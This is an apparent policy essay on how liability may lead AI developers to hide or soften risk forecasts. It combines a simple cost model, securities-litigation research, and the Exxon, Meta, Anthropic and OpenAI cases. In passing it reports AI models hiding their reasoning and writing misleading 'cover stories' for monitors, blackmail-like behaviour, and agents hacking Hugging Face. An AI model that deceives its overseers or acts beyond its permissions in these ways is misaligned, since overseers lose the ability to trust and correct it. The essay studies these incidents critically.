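Suppose a developer's researchers have written a worrying forecast and the company has to decide whether to publish it. Let *D* be the expected liability that publishing would add. If the company hides the forecast, a plaintiff may still obtain it in discovery. Let *q* be the chance of that, and *C* the liability it would add. Liability alone favours publishing when

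*qC* > *D*

*C* is normally much larger than *D*, for two reasons. First, a hidden forecast looks like concealment, which can support a claim of deception or a demand for punitive damages. Second, *D* is an average that includes futures in which nobody is hurt and nobody sues, while *C* applies only once a plaintiff has the document.

Here are two cases with invented numbers. In one, five researchers predict in a memo that AI will escape human control within ten years. Few people have seen the memo, and a lawsuit in which it would matter may never be filed. In the other, hundreds of employees have read a forecast that their company's chatbot will give dangerous advice in long conversations, and families are already suing.

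| Hidden forecast | *D* | *C* | *q* | *qC* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control within ten years | $30 million | $200 million | 5% | $10 million | Hide it |
| Dangerous advice from the chatbot | $30 million | $200 million | 40% | $80 million | Publish it |

With these figures, the company should publish if the chance of exposure is above 15%, which is *D* divided by *C*. Anything that makes exposure more likely, such as protection for whistleblowers, therefore gives the company more reason to publish, as does anything that lowers *D*. If a warning protects the company, as OpenAI's did when Walters sued, *D* is negative and publishing is cheaper whatever the chance of exposure.

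The model leaves out a third choice, which is to stop putting forecasts in writing. Suppose the chatbot team discusses its worries only in meetings, and there is a 5% chance that a witness later describes those meetings under oath. The expected liability drops to $10 million, $20 million less than for publishing a forecast and $70 million less than for hiding a written one. A rule that punishes concealment more heavily raises *C*, which makes hiding a written forecast less attractive but also increases the benefit of having no written forecast to hide.

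Leaving forecasts unwritten leads to worse decisions, because people can't easily check them later, combine them or pass them to a colleague who joins next year. If a written forecast would improve the company's planning by more than $20 million, the company should still write and publish it. A forecast about next year's product may well be worth that much. A forecast about the fate of humanity may add very little to the company's planning, even if it is worth a great deal to humanity.

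The law only partly limits the strategy of staying ignorant of risks. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents but generally has no duty to create new ones. Ignorance is a poor defence to negligence if a careful developer would have tested for the risk, but it is more useful against punitive damages, which depend on what the company actually knew. Courts can treat a company that deliberately avoided the facts as if it knew them, but the plaintiff must prove that the avoidance was deliberate.

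### What shareholder lawsuits do to profit forecasts

Many American companies publish profit forecasts, although no law requires it. When profits disappoint, shareholders may sue because the forecast was too optimistic or because the company failed to warn them.

Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News*, studied 93 randomly chosen NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. The companies volunteered information about their earnings only about once for every ten quarterly reports. Billings and Cedergren (2015) note in *Strategic Silence, Insider Selling and Litigation Risk* that 25% of the companies with large bad news coming warned investors, while only 6% of those with large good news announced it early. Skinner attributed this difference to fear of lawsuits, since shareholders who have been warned can't easily complain that the company withheld the news.

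Skinner also found that companies tended to give good news as a figure or a range for the year's earnings, and bad news as a brief comment without numbers about the current quarter. An AI executive who talks of "serious risks" without giving a percentage is doing something similar.

Researchers took longer to establish whether a warning prevents a lawsuit. In *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), Skinner found that companies volunteered information more often in quarters that led to lawsuits than in other quarters. The worst news leads to both warnings and lawsuits, so this pattern doesn't show that warnings cause lawsuits. Billings and Cedergren later compared companies that shareholders had sued with similar companies they hadn't sued, and found that warnings lowered the risk of a lawsuit.

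Even so, 74% of companies with bad news coming gave no warning in the decade after October 2000, almost the same share as in Skinner's sample. Managers' own trading helps to explain this. The more shares they sold after one quarter's results, the less likely they were to have warned about the next quarter. So the fourth premise can fail because other incentives sometimes outweigh the legal one, and these can encourage silence even when the law encourages disclosure.

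Congress gave forecasts a safe harbour in 1995, partly because it believed that fear of lawsuits was keeping companies quiet. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson tested this on 523 computer and drug companies in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (2001). After the law passed, more of the companies forecast their earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was greatest among the companies that had been most at risk of a lawsuit, and the forecasts were no less accurate than before. This is good evidence that lawsuits had been discouraging forecasts. But the late 1990s were a technology boom, and the companies most exposed to lawsuits may have been the ones with the most exciting news.

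Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, followed companies through 827 disclosure-related class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, the companies were less likely to forecast earnings or hold earnings calls. The forecasts they did make did not look as far ahead, contained fewer numbers and gave wider ranges. These forecasts were as accurate as before, so the managers had apparently not become worse at forecasting. Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that lawsuits discourage companies from making statements they might later be held accountable for, even with the safe harbour in place.

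That conclusion may be too broad. Lowry (2009) pointed out in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'* that managers worried about lawsuits treat good and bad news differently. Later research found that companies that shareholders sued between 2001 and 2015 forecast good news less often afterwards, but warned of bad news more often and sooner.

### Two experiments with opposite results

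Companies that get sued differ from other companies in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a lawsuit. Two groups of researchers avoided this problem by studying changes in the law that affected only some states.

*Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) studies derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board's permission before every such suit. Boards usually refuse, since most of the directors are often defendants, and the number of suits fell by about a third. The paper compares companies incorporated in these states with those incorporated elsewhere, using 30,873 annual observations from 1998 to 2007.

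When suits became harder to bring, companies issued more earnings forecasts, of both good and bad news, and their forecasts became more accurate. The effect was strong among companies in uncertain businesses, where an honest forecast is most likely to prove wrong. AI developers are also in a very uncertain business. But only five states changed their law during the years covered by the forecast data, so the result depends on fewer legal changes than the size of the sample suggests.

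Joel Houston of the University of Florida and three colleagues used a similar method and found the opposite, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). In 1999 the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states unexpectedly made class actions harder to bring by requiring shareholders to allege facts strongly suggesting that managers had been deliberately reckless. The researchers matched 467 companies in those states with 467 similar ones elsewhere and followed them from four years before the ruling to four years after it.

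Before the ruling, the two groups forecast about equally often. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. When the Supreme Court made the standard more uniform in 2007, the western companies became more likely to forecast again. The researchers found a similar decline in Nevada after a 2001 change in state law lowered the risk of lawsuits there. In these cases, the threat of a lawsuit had been encouraging companies to forecast.

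One reason for the disagreement is that the two groups studied different kinds of lawsuit. Boone, Fich and Griffin (2023), in *Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment*, point out that the class actions concern what a company told investors, while derivative suits can concern almost any misconduct by managers. They argue that making derivative suits harder changed how companies operated, and that these operational changes account for most of the effect on what investors knew. They also found that the gap between better-informed and worse-informed investors widened, even though companies were issuing more forecasts.

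The effect of a legal change also depends on whether it protects speech or silence. The 1995 safe harbour specifically protects forecasts, so it made speaking safer, but companies still faced liability for withholding required disclosures. The 1999 ruling made it harder to sue over misleading omissions as well as false statements, so companies that had been issuing warnings to avoid lawsuits had less reason to continue.

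*Economic effects of litigation risk on corporate disclosure and innovation* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2023) offers a third explanation, based on how bad the news is. In its mathematical model, an owner who is selling a company decides whether to reveal bad news to the buyers. If the news is moderately bad, the owner keeps quiet, because the buyers' losses would be too small for a lawyer to take the case. If it is very bad, a lawsuit becomes likely and the owner reveals it. If it is extremely bad, the owner hides it again, because selling at an inflated price is worth more than avoiding the penalty.

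In this model, the right to sue also makes silence more profitable, because buyers who expect compensation if the owner has deceived them will pay more for a company whose owner says nothing. Which of the two effects is stronger depends on how common lawsuits already are. If the owner knows much more than the buyers, extra legal risk reduces disclosure where lawsuits are rare and increases it where they are frequent. Nobody has tested the model on AI developers, but its prediction about extremely bad news is worrying, because a developer that admitted it couldn't control its best AI system might lose its whole business.

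### How far the comparison goes

Profit forecasts and AI forecasts are both largely voluntary, and both are uncertain when a company makes them. A judge or jury then assesses them years later, knowing what happened.

The biggest difference between listed companies and AI developers is how soon hidden information is revealed. A listed company has to report its actual earnings within months, so a manager who hides bad news can expect shareholders to discover it soon. In the simple model, *q* is close to 100%. A risk estimate in an AI developer's files might stay there for years. The pressure to warn early that Skinner described is therefore weaker for AI developers, unless lawsuits or employees are likely to reveal their documents.

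Candour also protects a developer much better against lawsuits by investors than against lawsuits by strangers. A warning lets shareholders reduce their losses by selling or demanding a lower price, but it does nothing for a stranger whom an AI agent injures.

What counts as bad news is also less clear. A forecast that AI will soon do all of a developer's research would excite many shareholders and alarm almost everyone else. The accounting studies can't show whether the developer would publish such a forecast as good news or withhold it as an admission.

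The studies suggest looking for changes in what forecasts contain, because companies that have been sued often keep making forecasts but give fewer numbers and shorter horizons. They may also add more warnings. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) found that companies add cautionary language when their legal risk rises and don't remove it when the risk falls. An AI developer could publish a longer list of dangers every year while becoming vaguer about how likely each one is.

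Giving up forecasts altogether can lower a company's share price. Rajgopal (2006) examined 96 companies that publicly stopped issuing quarterly earnings forecasts and found that their shares returned an average of −4.8% over the three days around the announcement. Outside analysts then forecast less accurately and disagreed more. Investors may have guessed, often correctly, that the companies were expecting trouble. An AI developer that had raised billions of dollars on bold predictions and suddenly stopped making them would invite the same suspicion.

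### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon is the best-known example of a company whose forecasts contradicted its public statements. In 2015 journalists found internal documents showing that its scientists had been warning executives about potentially catastrophic global warming since at least 1977.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, January 2023) examined the accuracy of Exxon's forecasts. The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 projections of future temperatures, published or circulated between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues. The other four came from outside research that they had passed on.

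Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on how the researchers counted them. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists did. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is perfect and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures wouldn't change. Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The three scenarios that NASA scientist James Hansen presented when he warned Congress about global warming in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

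The company's leaders sounded much less certain. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that it lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

Exxon published some of its research. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers, and one of them, from 1985, contained the most accurate projection, with a score of 99%. Another good projection appeared in a 1982 briefing that was marked proprietary and went only to managers. The company's offence, if it committed one, was mainly that it told the public something different from what its scientists told each other and the readers of specialist journals. An AI developer could do the same by putting its risk estimates in technical papers while its executives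 reassure the public.

By the time the study appeared, dozens of American cities, counties and states were suing oil companies. Massachusetts, for example, alleges that Exxon long knew the causes and consequences of climate change and ran campaigns to deceive the public. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in some of these lawsuits, which is a reason to read their account of Exxon's motives with some caution. Others can more easily check their comparison of projections with thermometer readings.

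The executives who chose concealment may have had little to lose. The internal warnings from 1977 surfaced 38 years later, in 2015. At 5% interest, a company could have covered a $1 billion bill in 2015 by setting aside about $157 million in 1977, and most of the managers responsible would have retired long before the bill arrived. AI developers have less time, because they forecast events a few years away and plaintiffs are already asking for their documents.

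Executives could also wrongly conclude from Exxon's experience that it is safer not to make forecasts. Supran and colleagues chose the company partly because its research programme was so well documented, and an oil company that had never hired a climate scientist would have left no projections to find.

### Exxon's win in New York

A plaintiff who has a company's hidden documents can still lose. New York's attorney general accused Exxon of misleading investors about how it prepared for future climate regulation. Exxon had said its planning included a "proxy cost" of carbon, but the state alleged that the company often used a lower figure internally, or none. The claim looked promising because it compared a public statement with private practice.

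Exxon won in December 2019, after a trial. Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had failed to prove that the company made any material misstatement that "misled any reasonable investor" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2019). By then the state had dropped two of its four claims. The main one left was under the Martin Act, New York's securities law, as Larson (2019) explained in *Exxon Mobil Beats New York’s Climate-Change Accounting Case*. The state lost even though the Martin Act is one of the laws most favourable to plaintiffs, since it doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive anyone.

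In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019), Justice Ostrager of the New York Supreme Court called the matter "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case" and did not decide whether Exxon had misled the public about climate science. The state did not appeal, as Exxon's lawyer Anderson (2020) told a federal appeals court the month after the ruling.

The loss suggests *C* can be much smaller than the headlines imply. An investor suing an AI developer over a secret risk estimate would also have to prove that the developer's public statements were misleading, and its general warnings about catastrophe would make that harder.

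### Meta's lawyers and its research on young users

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, gave journalists internal studies of the company's products. In one, staff had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The studies still became central to the lawsuits that followed, and anyone at Meta could see that researching harm to users had created a legal problem.

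The District of Columbia is suing Meta for allegedly misleading the public about the dangers its platforms pose to young people. During discovery, Meta tried to withhold communications in which its lawyers had advised its researchers. It relied on attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's requests for legal advice confidential. The privilege has an exception for clients who use a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud.

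In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court applied that exception. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit parts of their work on harm to teenagers to reduce the company's potential liability. Meta replied that these were ordinary conversations between lawyers and a client, and that nobody had deleted any research findings. The judge was deciding whether the District could have the documents, and lifting the privilege requires less evidence of wrongdoing than the District would need at trial.

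The ruling makes it riskier for a company to rely on lawyers to keep information secret. Even without the exception, the privilege protects conversations with a lawyer but not the facts discussed in them, so an AI developer can't make a forecast secret just by copying its legal department on the email. In the model, *q* is higher than an executive might hope, and *C* grows if the plaintiff can also show the jury the advice to cut the findings.

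Lawyers can still lawfully tell researchers to avoid speculation, correct claims that go beyond the data, and leave legal words such as "negligent" out of technical reports. Some of this advice improves research. It can also teach researchers which subjects attract lawyers' attention, and some will choose other subjects. Although a court can order a company to produce an early draft of a report, there are no results to produce if nobody proposed the study.

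## Have AI companies begun to say less than they expect?

Proving that a company says less than it expects would take an internal forecast and a clearly weaker public statement made at about the same time. Discovery in the current lawsuits may produce such a pair, but none seems to have come from a frontier developer yet. For now, outsiders can only compare a company's public statements with each other and with what its employees say.

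### What would count as evidence

If a company describes the same danger differently in a prospectus, a court filing, testimony to Congress and its chief executive's essays, all within a few weeks, its leaders are probably choosing their words for each audience rather than changing their minds. In that case, at least one audience is getting a milder description of the danger.

Comparing statements from before and after a legal threat is harder for AI developers. Accounting researchers could match companies that shareholders had sued with similar companies that had not been sued. But plaintiffs are suing nearly all the big American AI developers at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

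A company may also become less candid for reasons that have little to do with liability:

- Securities rules limit publicity before a company first sells shares, and companies customarily stay quiet for another 25 days. If this is the reason, they should start talking again afterwards.
- A company may soften whatever annoys the government of the day.
- It may hide details of its newest models from competitors, though this gives it no reason to drop general warnings.
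- Public relations staff prefer good news to bad, even when nobody could sue over the bad news.
- An executive may simply have become less worried, in which case the company's private forecasts should have become milder too.

Companies that fear liability are likely to remove mainly the statements that plaintiffs can use most easily, such as probabilities, dates and admissions about particular products. They are likely to keep vague warnings, which help protect them from lawsuits by their own shareholders.

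### Five descriptions of the danger from Anthropic

Between September and November 2026, while Anthropic prepared and completed its first sale of shares, its leaders and staff described the dangers of AI in several very different settings.

Evan Hubinger also wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" in the social media post that gave his 10% estimate, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). A few days later, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he discussed the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

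Amodei sounded calmer on television that month. Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the industry's harshest critics.

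The S-1 followed in October, and at the end of November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In it he wrote that nobody can reduce AI's risks to zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

| 2026 | Setting | Danger | Number or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Hubinger on social media | AI kills all humans | Above 10% within a decade |
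| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | A swarm of agents takes over the internet | Possible in 6–12 months |
| September | Amodei on television | "Things go wrong" | "Not all that high" |
| 26 October | Anthropic's S-1 | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | None |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | AI's risks in general | "Very small", with the right choices |

The television answer is the most awkward for Anthropic. A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, which few people would call "not all that high". He probably hadn't become much more optimistic, because he wrote in the essay of the same month that recent events had convinced him that more caution was needed. He may have chosen softer words for a television audience.

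Researchers who studied companies that shareholders had sued found them replacing numbers with phrases. But one interview isn't enough to show a change of policy, because television guests have always tried to sound reassuring and Amodei already disliked being asked for a probability in 2025.

### Was the S-1 too mild?

Mowshowitz makes the fullest case that Anthropic softened its views for investors. He objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats making AI behave as intended as a mostly "prosaic" problem, and wants to sound as normal as it can while still claiming a grand mission. Mills, reporting on the same document for Axios, called it "unusually candid". In it, Anthropic admits, for example, that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate,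 and implement" safety measures.

Both are right, because they are comparing the S-1 with different things. It is remarkably frank compared with other companies' filings. But Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere, which is the better test for under-reporting, and it is milder than those statements. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, puts the S-1's warning about AI systems that act harmfully "at scale" beside Amodei's prediction about the internet. The danger is similar, but only Amodei's essay indicates when investors might expect it.

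The gap is wider on what Anthropic intends to do. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors that its core business plan is "closing the loop", with AI building better AI, and that rivals will beat it if it fails. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that the industry must pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". In November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent the full version. These positions are compatible if Anthropic wants to close the loop only partway, but a shareholder who read only the S-1 might not know that the chief executive had doubts about the plan.

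Mowshowitz also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He got the impression from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model without waiting for other companies. Anthropic had been more cautious on this point than it sounded, and had perhaps kept quiet about its caution because investors don't usually reward delays.

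On 29 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Reece, 2026). A demand for documents from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in mid-October and the nonprofits' lawsuit in November came too late to have prompted that phrase. Earlier legal pressure could have influenced it, since the FTC had begun its inquiry in the summer and families had been suing OpenAI for a year.

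Publicity rules don't explain much either. The Securities and Exchange Commission generally exempts statements made more than 30 days before a public filing if they don't mention the offering. Amodei's first essay appeared 44 days before the filing. His second appeared 12 days after the registration took effect, when most companies would have told their chief executive to wait.

Two responses to the second essay accuse Amodei of being too hopeful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. They may be right about AI, but that wouldn't show that Amodei is saying less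 than he expects, because he could be sincerely too optimistic.

### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, this included data on jobs AI might replace, and at least two employees had reportedly quit over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope (CleanTechnica, *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue*, 2025).

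That reply doesn't rule out selective publication, because a team can study more subjects and still publish only the favourable results. OpenAI had recently publicised the team's finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. But Gizmodo doesn't identify any finished study that the company blocked, and the *Wired* report relied largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI was plausibly publishing selectively, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it left out.

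If OpenAI held back research on job losses, liability is an unlikely reason, because someone who loses a job to AI has no obvious claim against the company that trained the model. The head of the research team reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who specializes in politics and damage control. That suggests OpenAI worried about how the findings would look to voters and politicians.

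An earlier departure suggests the same thing. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, left in 2024 because the limits on publishing had "become too much". He blamed the company's high profile and the many angles from which it reviewed publications. Legal review may have been one of those angles, but he left about ten months before Adam Raine's family sued.

In October 2025, between Cunningham's departure and the *Wired* report, OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly gave target dates for automating AI research. So OpenAI was still willing to predict how capable AI would become, and any reluctance was about predicting AI's effects on workers.

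### Three dismissals

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not say what they had done or link the dismissals to METR. It told Chan (2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*) that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

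Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. The letter also says that Balesni's outside contacts were part of an effort to keep AI models' reasoning readable across the industry, and that senior OpenAI staff knew about them.

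It is hard to choose between these accounts. The researchers' version is specific, but they have an obvious interest in being believed. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public, including the risk that they will sue. But because its account is vague, outsiders can't check it, and other staff can't tell which conversations with outside experts are still safe.

Staff might therefore become more cautious even if OpenAI was justified in dismissing all three. Korbak and colleagues say this is already happening, and describe former colleagues as "afraid to speak". Korbak's group also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to reduce METR's access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments. Whether METR and other evaluators get the "employee-like access"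 that Altman promised on 12 September will be better evidence than either side's statements.

In October, when the FTC was demanding documents about the same incident, OpenAI had legal reasons to control what its staff told outsiders. But neither account gives lawyers or lawsuits as the reason for the dismissals, and companies guard confidential information for many other reasons.

### What employees told Axios

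On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, using more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest models. The sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In debates inside the two companies, some employees thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

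Amodei wrote six days later that he still thought it was possible to build AI safely. The contrast looks like under-reporting, but he may also just disagree with the employees. A company with thousands of employees doesn't have a single internal forecast, and its chief executive isn't obliged to adopt the gloomiest one. Several of the employees told Mills that executives had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks. If that is true, the executives sincerely underestimate the risks rather than hide what they expect.

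Much of what the employees described was already public, including the S-1's warning about models that hide their objectives, which Nolan had reported in October. But Anthropic had not told investors that many of its staff doubted whether it could release its newest models at all. An investor would probably have wanted to know that, though it isn't clear how many employees had these doubts when the company filed.

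The companies had not hidden how capable the unreleased models were. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and the company announced the result. The announcement suggests that Anthropic was not trying to keep people from expecting too much of its technology.

Nobody in Mills's report blames lawyers for the gap between employees' fears and public statements. The employees mainly worried that executives would put profits before safety. They spoke anonymously, which fits the fear that Korbak and colleagues described, but people who leak to journalists nearly always do so anonymously.

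### Warnings that continued despite the lawsuits

Lawsuits have not frightened Altman or Amodei into silence. Florida sued Altman personally in June 2026 and quoted his old warnings against him. In September, he and Amodei both called for slower AI development, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). AI users then brought their antitrust suit over the supposed agreement to slow down, and in November the nonprofits quoted Amodei in their own suit. Less than three weeks later, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development.

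*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from that essay in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic's security and alignment had not yet reached the standard it had decided to require for training its next generation of models. Anthropic therefore delayed the training by at least six weeks, to January. A cautious lawyer would have tried to delete the admission, because a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company knew its existing precautions weren't good enough. Anthropic might reply that it found a problem and stopped to fix it, as a careful company should.

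In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic had also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research under human supervision in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it may be quite inaccurate. Even so, the nonprofits seeking a court ban on autonomous AI research can cite it as evidence of how quickly such research is growing.

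Employees also kept speaking publicly. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, supported Hubinger and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said he was posting in a personal capacity. In late November, Mills still described Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead, so he had apparently not lost his job over the 10% estimate.

The companies' public risk estimates are close to those of researchers with much less to lose from a lawsuit. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei's estimate is 25%. If the companies are under-reporting the danger, their private estimates must be well above their public ones.

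Alexander argues against the claim that developers exaggerate the danger to raise their share prices, pointing out that many of the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Those earlier warnings are also a useful baseline, because if Altman or Amodei stopped saying something he had said for ten years, it would be more noticeable than silence from an executive who had never discussed the subject.

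### How earlier forecasts turned out

If companies had been hiding what they expected, events should have kept outrunning their public forecasts. The better-known capability forecasts don't show this.

| Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: within two to three years, AI might supply the missing steps for a large biological attack | In June 2026 OpenAI reported a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats | About right |
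| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | AI wrote over 90% of Anthropic's own code in September 2026 | Too early |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields could appear as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but its ability in other fields was less clear | Undecided, but looking reasonable |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 | AI was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research | Probably about right |
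| OpenAI, October 2025: a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 | | Not yet due |
| Amodei, September 2026: a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet in 6–12 months | | Not yet due |

The clearest miss was the forecast about code that Amodei made at the Council on Foreign Relations. Nine months after his deadline, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. That was a weaker claim than the 90% he had forecast, and it covered only major AI companies, which adopt AI sooner than banks or hospitals do. The S-1 later put Anthropic's figure at over 90%, about a year after the deadline.

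The forecast about Nobel Prize winners is harder to judge. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis has passed the standard Anthropic had in mind for that field. "Most fields" also includes biology and engineering, where confirming a good idea still takes months of experiments. Mills reports that internal models don't yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but Anthropic set a lower standard. The forecast said "as soon as", and its window runs to the end of 2027.

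OpenAI's target of building an AI research intern is vague because interns vary in ability. The best evidence on whether OpenAI has met it comes from Anthropic, a competitor. An AI that led a quarter of Anthropic's research would be doing far more than an ordinary intern could, so OpenAI has met its target if its progress has been similar. Amodei wrote in September that AI across the industry was starting to build its successors.

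On the whole, these forecasts were about right or too bold. Mills writes that recent breakthroughs "shocked researchers", so they went further than many people inside the companies expected. They therefore don't show that the companies were under-reporting their expectations.

This record provides little evidence about the effect of the current lawsuits, because every forecast that has come due was made before the 2026 suits. Legal pressure would show up in the forecasts that companies are making now, or have decided not to make, and most of those can't be checked until 2027 or later. The table also includes only forecasts bold enough for people to remember.

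### Signs of the lawyers

None of these episodes shows that a company withheld a forecast because of liability. Lawyers clearly shaped two of the milder statements. OpenAI's lawyers were trying to win a case when they wrote the motion that dismissed Stuart Russell's fears as "alarmist". The motion shows what OpenAI wanted to keep from one jury, but not that the company had stopped warning everyone else, since Altman continued to do so.

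Anthropic's S-1 lists lawyers from two outside firms on its cover, along with four of its own, and some of them presumably argued over the sentence about existential risk. They may have removed a probability or a date, but they may just as easily have added warnings that the executives would have left out, since listing risks can help protect a company under securities law. Only the earlier drafts would show which, and attorney-client privilege probably protects many of the comments on them.

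A small change between Amodei's two essays looks more like a response to a lawsuit. In September, the second step of his plan was that "frontier AI companies within democratic countries coordinate" on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. AI users then sued Anthropic and its rivals, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. In November, Amodei summarised the step as "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI", wording that an antitrust lawyer would much prefer.

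Amodei may just have been shortening the sentence for an essay about legislation. He had also acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. If a lawyer did suggest the change, they were worried about agreements between companies. Amodei's warnings about what AI might do stayed in print.

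## Rules that could protect candid forecasts

AI executives were still publishing forecasts in late 2026, but Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies on them to discover those risks.

Lawmakers could keep forecasts out of evidence, limit companies' liability, let companies file forecasts confidentially, or require companies to disclose them. They have tried all four in other fields.

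To compare these rules, suppose a developer publishes an estimate of a 20% chance that one of its AI agents will break into another organisation's computers within a year without anyone asking it to. Eight months later, one of its agents shuts down a hospital's network and a patient dies. The family sues the developer for negligence and asks for punitive damages, and its lawyer cites the 20% estimate on the first page of the complaint.

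A good rule would leave the developer no worse off for publishing an estimate than for hiding it, and would still let the family win if the developer was careless. In the invented example of a memo about loss of control, publishing the memo added $30 million to the company's expected liability, while hiding it added $10 million. Publishing would become the cheaper choice only if a rule offset more than that $20 million difference.

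### The law that protected warnings about the year 2000

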